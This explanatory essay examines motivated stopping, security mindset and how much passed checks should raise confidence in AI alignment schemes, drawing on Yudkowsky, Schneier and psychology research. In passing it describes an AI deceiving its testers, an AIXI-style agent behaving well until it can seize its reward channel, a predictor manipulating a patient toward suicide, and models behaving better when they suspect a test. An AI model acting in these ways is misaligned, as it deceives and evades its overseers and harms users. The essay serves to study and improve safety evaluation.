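# Security mindset and motivated stopping in judging AI alignment proposals

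## What do "motivated stopping" and "security mindset" mean?

*Motivated stopping* means ending a search for evidence or options early because the current answer is welcome. Suppose a researcher hopes that a method of training AI systems is safe. The method rewards a model whenever human raters approve of its answers, and she reasons that training will push the model away from harm because raters dislike harmful answers. She tries a few hundred prompts, the answers look fine, and she moves on to other work. She never asks about answers that do harm while looking harmless, which would earn the same reward. Some alignment researchers offer *security mindset* as a defence against motivated stopping. It is the habit, taken from computer security, of asking how a system, or the argument for its safety, could fail.

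Her training method is an *alignment proposal*, a plan for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, with an argument for why the plan would work. Stopping early matters more because bad proposals may not fail quickly or visibly. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, points out that a capable enough AI system could deceive the people testing it. The post compares the testers to an eight-year-old choosing between adult job candidates, some of them manipulative.

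Problems can also appear late without the AI deceiving anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives the example of AIXI in *AI safety mindset*. AIXI is a mathematical design for a general-purpose agent that maximises a number it receives through a reward channel. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined the agent's creators controlling that channel to train it. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, noticed that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel. An agent too weak to do that gets the most reward by pleasing its programmers, so anyone testing it would see good behaviour until it became able to seize the channel.

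### Stopping, and refusing to stop

The term "motivated stopping" comes from Yudkowsky (2007), *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, which complains that most psychology experiments hand people a set of options or a packet of evidence. In ordinary life, people have to find both and decide when they have enough. Someone buying a house, for example, visits several, reconsiders how much a short commute is worth, and eventually stops and chooses. A hidden motive can bias the decision to stop, just as it can bias how people interpret evidence. Motivated stopping is when a buyer sees no more houses because they have fallen for the current favourite. If they dread the obvious choice, they may instead keep looking. Yudkowsky calls this *motivated continuation*, which means asking for more evidence because the current answer is unwelcome.

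Yudkowsky builds this pair on a distinction he takes from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, about how people judge evidence they already have. They ask whether the evidence allows a conclusion they want to accept, but whether it compels one they want to reject. The economist Robert Frank, whom Bet On It's *Divorce and Motivated Reasoning in the WaPo* quotes, phrases these questions as "Can I believe it?" and "Must I believe it?" Mixed evidence will usually allow several conclusions and compel none, so the same test results can reassure a hopeful reader and leave a doubter unmoved, even when both have read them correctly. Yudkowsky extends this asymmetry from the standard of proof to how long people keep searching for evidence.

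People caught in this do not feel that they are cheating. Nicholas Epley and Gilovich, in an essay that Conversable Economist's *what are motivated beliefs* (2016) quotes, write that preferences influence how people gather evidence, process arguments and recall experience, and that the biased beliefs which result "feel objective". Introspection is therefore a poor detector, and Yudkowsky's warning signs look at the cost of the missing evidence instead:

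- Suspect motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable conclusion while fast, cheap evidence is still lying around: a website to visit, a reply to a counterargument, five minutes by the clock spent trying to think of a better option.
- Suspect motivated continuation when the evidence leans an unwelcome way and someone calls for more of it, of an expensive kind that nobody can gather soon. An hour's open-minded discussion is fine, Yudkowsky adds in a note. Waiting ten years for another $20 million study is another matter.

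The cost of further study is a useful sign of motivated continuation because an outsider can estimate it without guessing at anyone's motives. It isn't proof, because sometimes the expensive study is the one that would settle the question. People who ask for more scrutiny of an alignment proposal can be accused of motivated continuation whether or not they deserve it.

A reader's comment under the essay gives an example from mathematics. If someone drops toothpicks at random on a floor ruled with evenly spaced lines, a toothpick shorter than the spacing crosses a line with probability 2L/π, where L is its length as a fraction of the spacing. Counting the crossings therefore gives an estimate of π. The experimenter Lazzarini reported a value correct to six decimal places, far more accurate than chance should allow. According to the commenter, Lazzarini worked in batches, of a size that made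 the fraction 355/113 a likely result, and stopped when he got it. Even if he recorded every toss accurately, the result would be worthless as a test, because he used it to decide when to stop.

This bias has more influence in alignment research than in most fields. Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, and that broad questions about alignment offer little or no quick, clear feedback. Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive bias before moving to alignment, also says that people's motives could bias them in different directions, because some want to look forward to a bright future and others are attached to an identity as someone farsighted enough to face doom.

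### Thinking about how things fail

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) gives the best-known description of the security mindset, mostly through examples. A toy company sold ant farms without the ants, and the buyer filled in a card to have some mailed. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier, a security expert, was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a stranger wrote down. Another example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, which people use to mark their valuables. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police. In the third example, a student on a security course at the University of Washington wrote about collecting her car from a dealership after giving only her last name. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but she wondered who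 else could take the car the same way.

Schneier says that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make things fail. Several readers objected that good engineers study failure too, and one gave the example of choosing a bolt that will break before the expensive casting does. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider failures nobody intends, such as those caused by a flood or a lightning strike, while security people consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. This distinction narrows Schneier's claim and makes it more believable. Cahalan also conceded that natural failures are often far more likely.

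Nearly a decade later, Yudkowsky (2017) divided the skill into two parts in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. He calls people who have neither part *happy innocents*. They picture their system working and do not ask how it might fail, and prompting them to ask does little good. In Yudkowsky's example, an amateur invents a cipher called Fast XOR, which combines a message with one repeated password. Anyone who can guess a long enough stretch of the message can work out the password. But when asked what could go wrong, the inventor may reply that a user who loses the password will lose the data forever because the encryption is too strong.

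*Ordinary paranoia* is Yudkowsky's name for imagining particular attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocking each, which many programmers can do. *Deep security* is the further skill of redesigning a system so that its safety rests on fewer assumptions. People with this skill also examine the *safety story*, the chain of claims that someone's belief in the system's safety depends on, and ask which of those claims might be false, even if they can't think of an attacker.

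### The password file

Yudkowsky's main example is a computer that has to check passwords. The simplest design stores every user's name and password in a file, and the argument that it is safe relies on the claim that no attacker can read that file. An ordinary paranoid tries to make sure of this by putting the file in a specially protected part of the disk. This helps somewhat, but the special code that protects the file gets less use, so it may have more undiscovered bugs, and an attacker may find a way to get data off the disk without going through that code.

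The next idea is to encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else, so that an attacker has to steal two things. But the computer must be able to decrypt the file whenever someone logs in, so the key is on the machine too, and an attacker may be able to trick the machine into decrypting the file. Hiding more keys in more places helps less than it seems to because, as Yudkowsky points out, the chance of getting the seventh key is not independent of the chance of getting the first two. Suppose each hiding place gives an attacker one chance in ten. If the hiding places failed independently, two would leave one chance in a hundred and seven would leave one in ten million. But if half of that one-in-ten risk comes from a single kind of bug that exposes the whole disk, the attacker's chance never falls below one in twenty, however many keys the designer hides.

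The deeper solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash function turns a password into a string of characters, and nobody has a practical way to reverse it. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored string. A thief who reads the file gets only strings that the login screen will not accept. Hashing therefore removes "nobody can read this file" from the safety story, whereas the barriers were only meant to make that claim more likely to be true.

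The system's security also depends on the hash being hard to reverse and on nobody catching the password in the computer's memory just after the user types it. Yudkowsky would still keep the file hard to read, as a second line of defence. He would also add a salt, a random string that the computer joins to each password before hashing, so that a thief cannot use a ready-made table of hashed common passwords.

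Hashing also removes the assumption less completely than the dialogue suggests. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's dialogue, daozaich, who had worked as a security consultant, pointed out that a thief with the hashed file can test guesses without the website's limit on login attempts. By daozaich's estimate, the thief will then crack any password with less than 45 bits of entropy, meaning fewer than about 35 trillion equally likely possibilities. Hashing therefore fully removes the assumption only for strong passwords, and it still matters a good deal who reads the file when users have weak ones.

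Extra barriers are not always shallow. Another commenter, niconiconi, cited Shamir's secret sharing, a method that splits an encryption key among several trustees so that an attacker must compromise most or all of them. This improves on hiding seven keys on one disk because the trustees can fail separately, while keys on the same disk cannot. The example therefore fits Yudkowsky's reasoning better than it fits the slogan that simpler is safer. Yudkowsky does not hold to that slogan himself, and grants that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

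Yudkowsky applies the same approach to AI. Someone had told him that an advanced system was unlikely to gain power so fast that it would outrun its overseers overnight. He answered that the design should not depend on that guess. Instead, the system should measure its own improvement and, past a fixed limit, suspend itself until a programmer has checked what happened. The true speed then no longer matters, provided the measuring and the suspending work. That is a large assumption, and Yudkowsky allows that some other mistake could defeat the design. He would still rather face that problem than have a system that does harm even when it works as intended.

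### How the habit is supposed to counter the bias

Motivated stopping is easy when a researcher asks "is there a reason to think this works?", because a single reason answers the question. Someone with a security mindset asks "what must be true for this to work?" The answer is a list of claims, and support for one leaves the others open. For the researcher with the approval-trained model, the list might include that raters can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, that the model will behave the same way when nobody is rating it, and that her few hundred prompts resemble what users will type. Her argument that raters dislike harm is still a good one, but it establishes none of these claims, so it isn't enough reason to stop checking.

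Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* links the habit directly to the bias. A designer's brain may "subtly flinch away" from lines of thought that would break the design, even after the designer has resolved to look hard. Asking "How does this break?" redirects some of that partiality toward finding flaws. Most proposals in a young field are flawed, so a person who sets out to argue that one fails is usually arguing for a true conclusion. But where most designs are sound, as with bridges by competent engineers, the same habit would produce many false alarms.

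*AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives an example of this change of question. It considers the suggestion that an AI would be safe if it only predicted well and gave text answers that it expected to achieve the user's stated goal. The obvious reason to expect safety is that such a system only talks, but the stated goal must also capture what the user wants. In a counterexample from Viliam Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and certain, because it predicts that the patient will then give up and commit suicide. That would end the disease at no cost, so the answer meets the stated goal. The post adds that infinite scepticism makes no sense and that researchers still have to think in probabilities.

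Changing the question does not remove the motive. A hopeful researcher can list her assumptions and then ask of each whether the evidence allows it, which is the same question she started with. She can also leave an awkward assumption off the list. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests restating each claim as a neutral fact, with no mention of success or failure, though he offers this as a guess about what might help.

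Ordinary paranoids can also stop too early, after blocking the attacks that came to mind. Yudkowsky describes a programmer who decides that bad passwords are the real danger and spends all the available time writing cleverer checks for them. He compares this to people who buy bottled water before a hurricane but never put up the shutters, because one big effort makes them feel they have dealt with the problem. Yet in the same dialogue, ordinary paranoids do not relax, and they invent new tests in the shower. The two descriptions are consistent if ordinary paranoids keep working but consider only the same kinds of attack. In alignment, the equivalent would be a researcher who collects every harmful answer that the raters missed, trains the model against each one, and never asks whether it was safe to rely on raters' approval.

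### Two skills or one?

John_Maxwell, a LessWrong commenter who had recently done well in a computer security class, replied under Yudkowsky's dialogue that ordinary paranoia and deep security probably lie on a continuum rather than differing in kind. Exam scores in the class had a single peak, whereas a skill that people either have or lack might have produced two. Yudkowsky had given as an example of shallow thinking the rule that a password must mix letters, numbers and symbols, when what matters is how hard the password is to guess. Maxwell disputed this example, saying the rule looked like the work of a programmer who chose the check that was easier to write. Maxwell also argued that most insecure software comes from organisations that lack even ordinary paranoia. At one company where Maxwell worked, an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print function on a web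 page instead of the sanitised one, a mistake that a text search of the code would have caught.

Yudkowsky already answers this doubt in the dialogue, where the philanthropist raises it. The security professional replies that real categories are often fuzzy, but that the two sorts of defence still seem to come from different kinds of thinking, and "whether you call the distinction qualitative or quantitative, the distinction remains."

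Neither side has much evidence. One class's exam scores are weak evidence about a talent for removing assumptions from a design, which the exam may never have tested. Yudkowsky relies on professional experience and a guess about how the people behind two password rules were reasoning. His answer concedes a good deal about people but keeps the claim about defences, which is easier to support because anyone can check whether a design's safety still depends on nobody reading the file.

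The rest of the disagreement matters for training. If the skill is a matter of degree, practice and the annotated list of security principles that Maxwell recommends should take most researchers a long way. If many people cannot make the last step, they need to follow Yudkowsky's advice to have a professional check their reasoning and "then actually listen." Schneier suspected that the mindset is much harder to teach than cryptography, and recommended watching the University of Washington course because its professor was trying to teach it anyway.

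## Do people stop checking sooner when they like the answer?

In most experiments, people stop checking sooner when they like the answer, though usually by a modest amount. The most direct test comes from *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez let students decide for themselves when a medical test had finished. The students wetted a strip of paper with saliva to learn whether they lacked a certain enzyme. Some were told that the strip would change colour if they had the deficiency, and others that it would change colour if they did not. The strip was plain paper that never changed colour, as the psychologist Dan Gilbert explains in an article that Decision Science News quotes.

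Everyone therefore saw no change in the strip, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The students with bad news took longer to decide that the test was complete. They were also more likely to recheck the result, thought of more unusual things in their recent lives that might have thrown it off, and rated the test as less accurate.

In another of the paper's experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards about him one at a time, and could stop once they had made up their minds. The cards were unflattering, and people who liked the student kept turning them over, looking for something good to report. People who disliked him, in Gilbert's words, "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day."

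These experiments are unusual because they measure when people stop checking. Most of the other studies give people a fixed set of arguments or articles and record how they treat each one.

### Harder on unwelcome arguments

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two studies, with 126 and 136 students, that timed the students as they read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and be objective, but they still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. When the students could choose whose arguments to read, they favoured sources they expected to agree with.

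The difference in reading times was weaker than later summaries suggest. On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer on unwelcome arguments than on welcome ones, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .068). The difference grew to between four and seven seconds among students who knew a lot about politics and held strong views. Seth Herd's review of this research for alignment researchers, *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, reports only the larger gap, which comes to 25–50% more time.

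The students used the extra time mostly to attack the unwelcome argument, judging by the extra thoughts they wrote down afterwards. By Herd's reading of the data, knowledgeable and committed students averaged only about half a thought per argument on improving the other side's case, and about the same on criticising their own. Edwards and Smith (1996) had already found this pattern with other controversial topics. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and used the time to look for refutations. It is fine to look hard at an argument one dislikes, but people who look less hard at arguments for a welcome conclusion let bad ones through.

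People also choose evidence selectively. William Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled studies in which participants could pick between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. Participants chose the supporting information about two times in three (odds of 1.92 to 1), but they preferred the challenging information when it would help them with something they were trying to do. For safety reviews, this suggests that a reviewer whose task is to find flaws may look for the evidence that a proposal's author avoids.

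The bias is of similar size once people have the evidence in front of them. Ditto (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled experiments on whether people judge the same information more favourably when it suits their politics. The average correlation was .245, so political fit accounted for about 6% of the variation in their judgements. Herd translates this into a difference of around 8–16% in ratings, such as 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, at .235 and .255.

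People are lenient towards their own reasoning even when they have no stake in the conclusion. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people solve logic problems and write a reason for each answer. They then showed participants what looked like other people's answers and reasons, but one of them was the participant's own. Among those who did not notice this, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong, which means they were able to spot the mistake but did so only when they thought someone else had made it.

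A researcher may accept a step in her own alignment proposal that she would have questioned in a stranger's paper. This is a separate problem from wishful thinking, because it can happen even when she has no strong hopes for the proposal.

### Bias, or different starting points?

Some of this behaviour could be reasonable. In Bayesian reasoning, people start with a probability for a claim and adjust it according to how strongly the evidence favours the claim over its alternatives. So someone with good grounds for a belief should be slower to accept evidence against it, because that evidence is more likely to be mistaken.

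Suppose a healthy student thinks there is a 5% chance that she lacks the enzyme, and the test is wrong 10% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%, so she has little reason to check further. A bad result raises it to only 32%. That result is still twice as likely to be wrong as right, so it makes sense for her to take the test again. With these numbers, an unbiased student would behave much like the students Ditto and Lopez observed.

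The same explanation fits much of the political research. Herd cites a formal proof by Little (2025) that when researchers know people's party but not what they already believed, unmotivated reasoners with different starting beliefs could have given the same answers. Taber and Lodge's ratings, many of the studies Ditto pooled, and Edwards and Smith's reading times can all be reinterpreted this way. People's preference for articles that support their views is harder to explain this way, though they may reasonably expect sources they agree with to be more reliable.

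Several newer designs rule out, or nearly rule out, the possibility that people distrust unwelcome answers only because they find them less likely. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) asks people factual questions with numerical answers and records each person's median guess, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Each person then gets a message, from a source that may or may not be truthful, saying that the right answer is above or below that number. Since the person considers both messages equally likely, the direction gives them no reason to trust or distrust the source. People still put more trust in messages that suited their politics.

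A second approach uses questions that are new to everyone. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values affect their factual beliefs, points out that people have no meaningful prior beliefs on a novel issue. If they still divide along political lines over new information about it, prior beliefs cannot be the reason.

Herd describes three more experiments that separate wishes from beliefs:

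- Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured people's prior beliefs directly. People rated a study's methods lower when they disliked its results than when they didn't know the results, and their preferences had an effect of their own, apart from their beliefs.
- Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) gave people a personality test and told them, falsely and at random, that they matched some national character, which put them on "team France" or a similar team. Even this feeble loyalty had a small effect on how they judged information.
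- Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave people a well-known logic puzzle and changed only how much they wanted the rule in it to be false.

Dawson and colleagues used the Wason selection task, which is close to what security mindset requires. In one version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. To test the rule, people must turn over the vowel and also the even number, since a vowel behind the even number would break it. In a meta-analysis of 228 experiments that Herd cites, only about 25% of people chose the even number. Dawson and colleagues replaced the letters and numbers with a rule implying that the participant might die early, or that an unflattering stereotype was true. About 50% then tested the rule properly, compared with about 15% of people who had no reason to dislike it.

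Starting beliefs do not explain Trouche's result well either. People may have good reason to trust their own reasoning over a stranger's, but that trust would not make them better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they think someone else wrote them.

Herd concludes that a good fraction of the measured bias is probably motivated, and that the direct evidence is still thin because psychologists only recently recognised the problem with the older designs. That seems fair. A researcher may reasonably check less when she has independent grounds to expect a scheme to work, but she cannot count the scheme's own supporting argument, because that is what she is supposed to be checking.

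### What delays stopping?

Telling people to be fair does very little to correct their bias. In *Considering the Opposite*, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction corrected the bias much better, and it did so again in an experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

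Both instructions rely on the same good intentions, but the second gives people something to do. The researcher in the previous section, who tried a few hundred prompts on her approval-trained model and liked the answers, could easily apply it. She could ask whether she would have blamed the prompts if the model had behaved badly. If so, the prompts weren't much of a test.

A *premortem* applies similar thinking to plans. A team imagines that its project has already failed and then writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, draws on research by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), who found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain than as merely possible. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested premortems on a plan for handling a flu epidemic and found that they lowered confidence in the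 plan more than ordinary critiques or lists of pros and cons did.

Neither result shows that premortems find the flaws that matter. Mitchell and colleagues counted reasons, and a longer list may just contain more bad ones. Veinott and colleagues measured confidence, which should fall if the plan is poor but not if it is good. A better experiment would be to plant known flaws in a set of plans, then count how many each method finds and how many false alarms it raises.

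Groups can also assign one person to object. The evidence suggests that this is worth doing but is a weak substitute for someone who really disagrees. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than devil's advocates did. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their initial view.

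Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) studied how disagreement affects the search for evidence in groups of employees and managers. Groups whose members had truly preferred different options searched less one-sidedly, and appointing a devil's advocate helped less. People may find it easy to discount objections from someone who is playing a role, and that person can stop once the duty seems done. An alignment team should expect some benefit from assigning one of its own members as breaker, the person who describes cases in which a scheme fails, but probably less than from inviting a researcher who thinks the scheme is wrong.

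### When nobody mentions security

All these remedies depend on people knowing there is something to check. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using the same problem as Yudkowsky's password file. In their first study (2017), 20 computer science students built the registration system for a website. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half nothing about security. No one in the second group stored them securely.

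Students in a laboratory might assume that security is somebody else's job, so Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) hired 43 freelance developers online for what looked like a real project. Eighteen first handed in a system that stored passwords as plain text. Fifteen of those 18 had received no instructions about security, but three had been told to store the passwords securely. When the researchers then asked for secure storage, some developers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Others used hash functions that experts had long considered too weak for the purpose.

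Most of these developers had never asked the question, which makes them closer to Yudkowsky's happy innocents. They were not stopping early because they liked an answer. A single sentence in the instructions changed what most of them did, so a plain written requirement can help a lot. But it could not give them the knowledge to tell a sound hash from a useless encoding. The same sentence would probably achieve less for an alignment proposal, because there is no agreed list of sound methods.

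### Can people learn security mindset?

Schneier suspected that security mindset was hard to teach, and no good experiment has yet settled whether he was right. In the most relevant study, *The Security Mindset* (2023), Koen Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the term. They identified three connected parts of the mindset: monitoring the world for things that look off, investigating them to find a flaw, and evaluating whether the flaw matters in context. These parts develop in different ways, so a course that improves one might do little for the others.

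Popular accounts of security mindset tend to leave out the third part, judging how important an anomaly is. Someone who notices and investigates every anomaly without doing this will produce a long list of worries with no priorities. The interviewees were mostly positive about their way of thinking, but they also described strain on their mental health, tension with colleagues and harm to their private lives.

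The study cannot show whether teaching works. Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed only people who believed they already had the mindset. They had no comparison group and did not test whether the interviewees found more flaws than their coworkers. A useful trial would randomly assign engineers to take a course or not, then give them all unfamiliar designs with hidden faults. If the course taught only familiar attacks, engineers who took it should get better at finding those but no better at finding new ones. The results would also bear on the dispute over whether ordinary paranoia and deep security differ only in degree.

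### How much of this applies to alignment research?

In May 2026 Herd argued that these biases matter more in alignment than laboratory results suggest, for two reasons. The first is that researchers get weak feedback on broad questions about alignment. Herd relies on a paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), who had held opposing views of expert intuition. They agreed that experts develop reliable intuitions when their field has stable regularities, they get enough practice, and they learn quickly and clearly whether they were right. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting doesn't.

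One possible objection is that some forecasters predict world events well. Herd replies that these "superforecasters" practised on many questions whose answers soon arrived, whereas the outcomes alignment researchers care about have not happened yet. This reply is weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a monitoring tool catches a certain kind of cheating, because a researcher can run the tool now and count the misses. Herd accepts that people can be justifiably confident about such questions. The danger is that they carry that confidence over to the larger claim that the AI system is safe.

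Herd's second reason is that biases can compound. A person chooses how to frame a question, selects evidence, judges it and later remembers it, and a small bias at each stage feeds into the next. Trusted colleagues may add their own biases. Herd expresses each bias as a Bayes factor, a number that multiplies the odds on a claim. A total factor of 2.3 would turn odds of 1 to 1, a 50% belief, into odds of 2.3 to 1, or about 70%.

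The table gives the factors for two of Herd's four types of thinker: an average scientist, who takes care to read both sides, and a typical participant in a psychology experiment.

| Stage | Average scientist | Typical participant | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.10 | 1.90 | Measured for the participant (Hart and colleagues); guess for the scientist |
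| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Estimated from experiments |
| Remembering evidence | 1.10 | 1.10 | Estimated from a few experiments with mixed results |
| The same four stages, through trusted people | 1.69 | 3.08 | Mostly guesses, with some evidence on judging |
| Total, after allowing for biases that pull different ways | 2.30 | 6.60 | The allowance is a guess |
| What a justified 50% belief becomes | 69% | 86% | |

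Herd also gives 58% for someone who works very hard at removing bias and 97% for someone in an echo chamber. Herd stresses that all the totals are very rough and invites readers to put in their own numbers.

For the scientist, only the factors for judging and remembering rest on experiments. Together they give a total of about 1.23, which raises the belief from 50% to 55%, so most of the climb to 69% comes from guesses. For the typical participant, the three measured stages alone give about 70%, mainly because of selective reading. The experiments support a noticeable bias in careful people, but the large totals depend on Herd's assumptions about framing and social influence.

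Even the measured factors rest on an extra assumption, because no experiment measured a Bayes factor directly. Herd treats a 12% higher rating for a welcome argument as if it multiplied the odds by 1.12. The table could understate the effect on a belief that rests on ten separate arguments, because the combined factor is about 3.1 if each argument gets that boost. It could also overstate the effect of selective reading, which could be much smaller than 1.9 if a reader knows that she mostly reads one side and discounts what she finds there.

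It also has no row for stopping checking early. Herd suspects that people's tendency to stop when they like the conclusion is a major factor on complex topics, and adds that they later remember the conclusion better than the reasoning. Nobody has measured how large that effect is over weeks or years of research. The nearest evidence is still from a study in which students watched a paper strip for a minute or two.

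### Students and experts

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people doing small paid tasks online, and few had much at stake. Herd thinks that expertise doesn't usually reduce the bias, because knowledge helps people defend a mistake as well as correct it. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students fit that account. But Herd notes that later studies failed to replicate some well-known findings that skilled reasoners are *more* biased.

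A study of judges is more encouraging. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016) asked 253 sitting judges, as well as lawyers, law students and members of the public, to interpret statutes. The judges disagreed about climate change and marijuana along the same cultural lines as the public, but the values of the judges and lawyers had no detectable effect on how they interpreted the statutes. The law students were almost as biased as the public. Professional training and practice may therefore protect people from bias within their own field, and experiments on students may exaggerate how biased professionals are in that field.

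This is only limited comfort for alignment researchers. Judges and lawyers have established methods, a long record of earlier cases, and opponents and higher courts that point out their mistakes. Researchers have something similar when they debug code or run a standard experiment, but much less when they predict how a far more capable AI system will behave. In a later study, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) found that developers at German companies stored passwords more securely than students and freelancers did, but like them did significantly better when told to make the storage secure. This suggests that the effect of an instruction on students can carry over to professionals even when average performance does not.

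### Which answer is the welcome one?

Alignment researchers do not always hope that a scheme will work. Herd lists hope for a bright future and pride in facing doom as motives, along with career investments and the opinions of people one respects, which can pull either way. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews evidence that the pull is strongest when a conclusion bears on someone's identity. A coffee drinker may resist news that coffee is unhealthy less because they like the taste than because drinking coffee is part of who they are. For a researcher known for warning that AI will end in disaster, evidence that a safety method works could be unwelcome for the same reason.

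Herd illustrates the disagreement with two estimates from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities, and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for things to go *well*, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. A long list of necessary steps tends to make the outcome look unlikely, so each man's framing favours his conclusion. This does not show that either man chose his framing for that reason, or that the framing produced his number. Herd could reconcile the two, but only with deliberate effort.

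Security mindset is meant to make people want to find flaws, and Dawson's participants show how useful that can be. Those who wanted a rule to be false were much better at testing it. But people may also stop searching because they are pleased to have found a flaw. A critic may describe one way an alignment proposal could fail and stop there, without asking whether the failure could occur in the system its author has in mind, or whether a small change would prevent it. Critics can also use Lord, Lepper and Preston's question by asking whether an objection would have seemed as convincing if it had counted against a conclusion they liked.

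## How much should a passed check raise confidence in a safety scheme?

A passed check should raise confidence in a scheme only to the extent that a flawed scheme would have been likely to fail it. If flawed schemes usually pass too, a pass is weak evidence of safety, however reassuring it feels. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase.

The rest of this section uses an invented example in which an alignment scheme has a 60% chance of a serious flaw. If there is a flaw, a confirming check, chosen to see whether the scheme works as intended, finds it 20% of the time. An adversarial check, chosen to make the scheme fail, finds the flaw 70% of the time. A scheme without a serious flaw passes every check.

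Now picture 100 such schemes, 60 flawed and 40 sound. A confirming check catches 12 of the flawed ones and passes the other 88 schemes, of which 48 are flawed. One confirming pass therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 60% to only 55%. An adversarial check catches 42 and passes 58, of which 18 are flawed, so a pass leaves a 31% chance. In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the check and *d* is the chance that the check would find it, then

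chance of a flaw after a pass = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Weak checks can add up. Five independent confirming passes lower the chance of a flaw to 33%, nearly as far as one adversarial pass does. Checks are independent here if a flaw that gets past one is no more likely than any other flaw to get past the next.

### Where the detection rates come from

In practice, researchers have to find out how often their checks catch flaws. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same test on a model they already know to be dangerous. If they expose the danger in nine attempts out of ten, *d* is about 90%. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

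How much a passed check should raise confidence also depends on how often the test wrongly flags an acceptable model. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. When it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. A high success rate for attacks can therefore make a test look more informative than it is.

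The same passed check can be strong evidence against a common fault but almost no evidence against a rare one. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model giving a harmful answer once in 100 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. At one harmful answer in 1,000 the chance is 59%, and at one in 10,000 it is 95%. More prompts don't always add evidence, because a hundred prompts count as only one trial if an expert chooses each one based on the last reply.

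A positive control also gives too high a detection rate if the model under test behaves better when it suspects a test and the control model doesn't.

### Checks that miss the same flaws

Now suppose the confirming checks have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of flaw that all of them would miss for the same reason. For instance, they might all use human raters, and so all miss harmful answers that look harmless. Say half of all flaws are invisible to every confirming check, and each check finds any other flaw 40% of the time. Each check still finds 20% of flaws overall, so someone who looked at one check at a time would notice no difference.

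But five passes now leave a 45% chance of a flaw instead of 33%. More confirming passes hardly help, because 30 of the 100 schemes have flaws that no confirming check can find. Those 30 pass every confirming check, as do the 40 sound schemes, so the chance of a flaw never falls below 43%. A sixth confirming pass would lower it only to 44%, while one adversarial pass would lower it to about 20%, provided the adversarial check finds the hidden flaws as often as the others.

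Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured blind spots like this in AI judges, the language models that developers use to decide which of two answers is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they compared the mistakes of ten judges, made from five openly available models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Using a standard approximation, *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, they estimated that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

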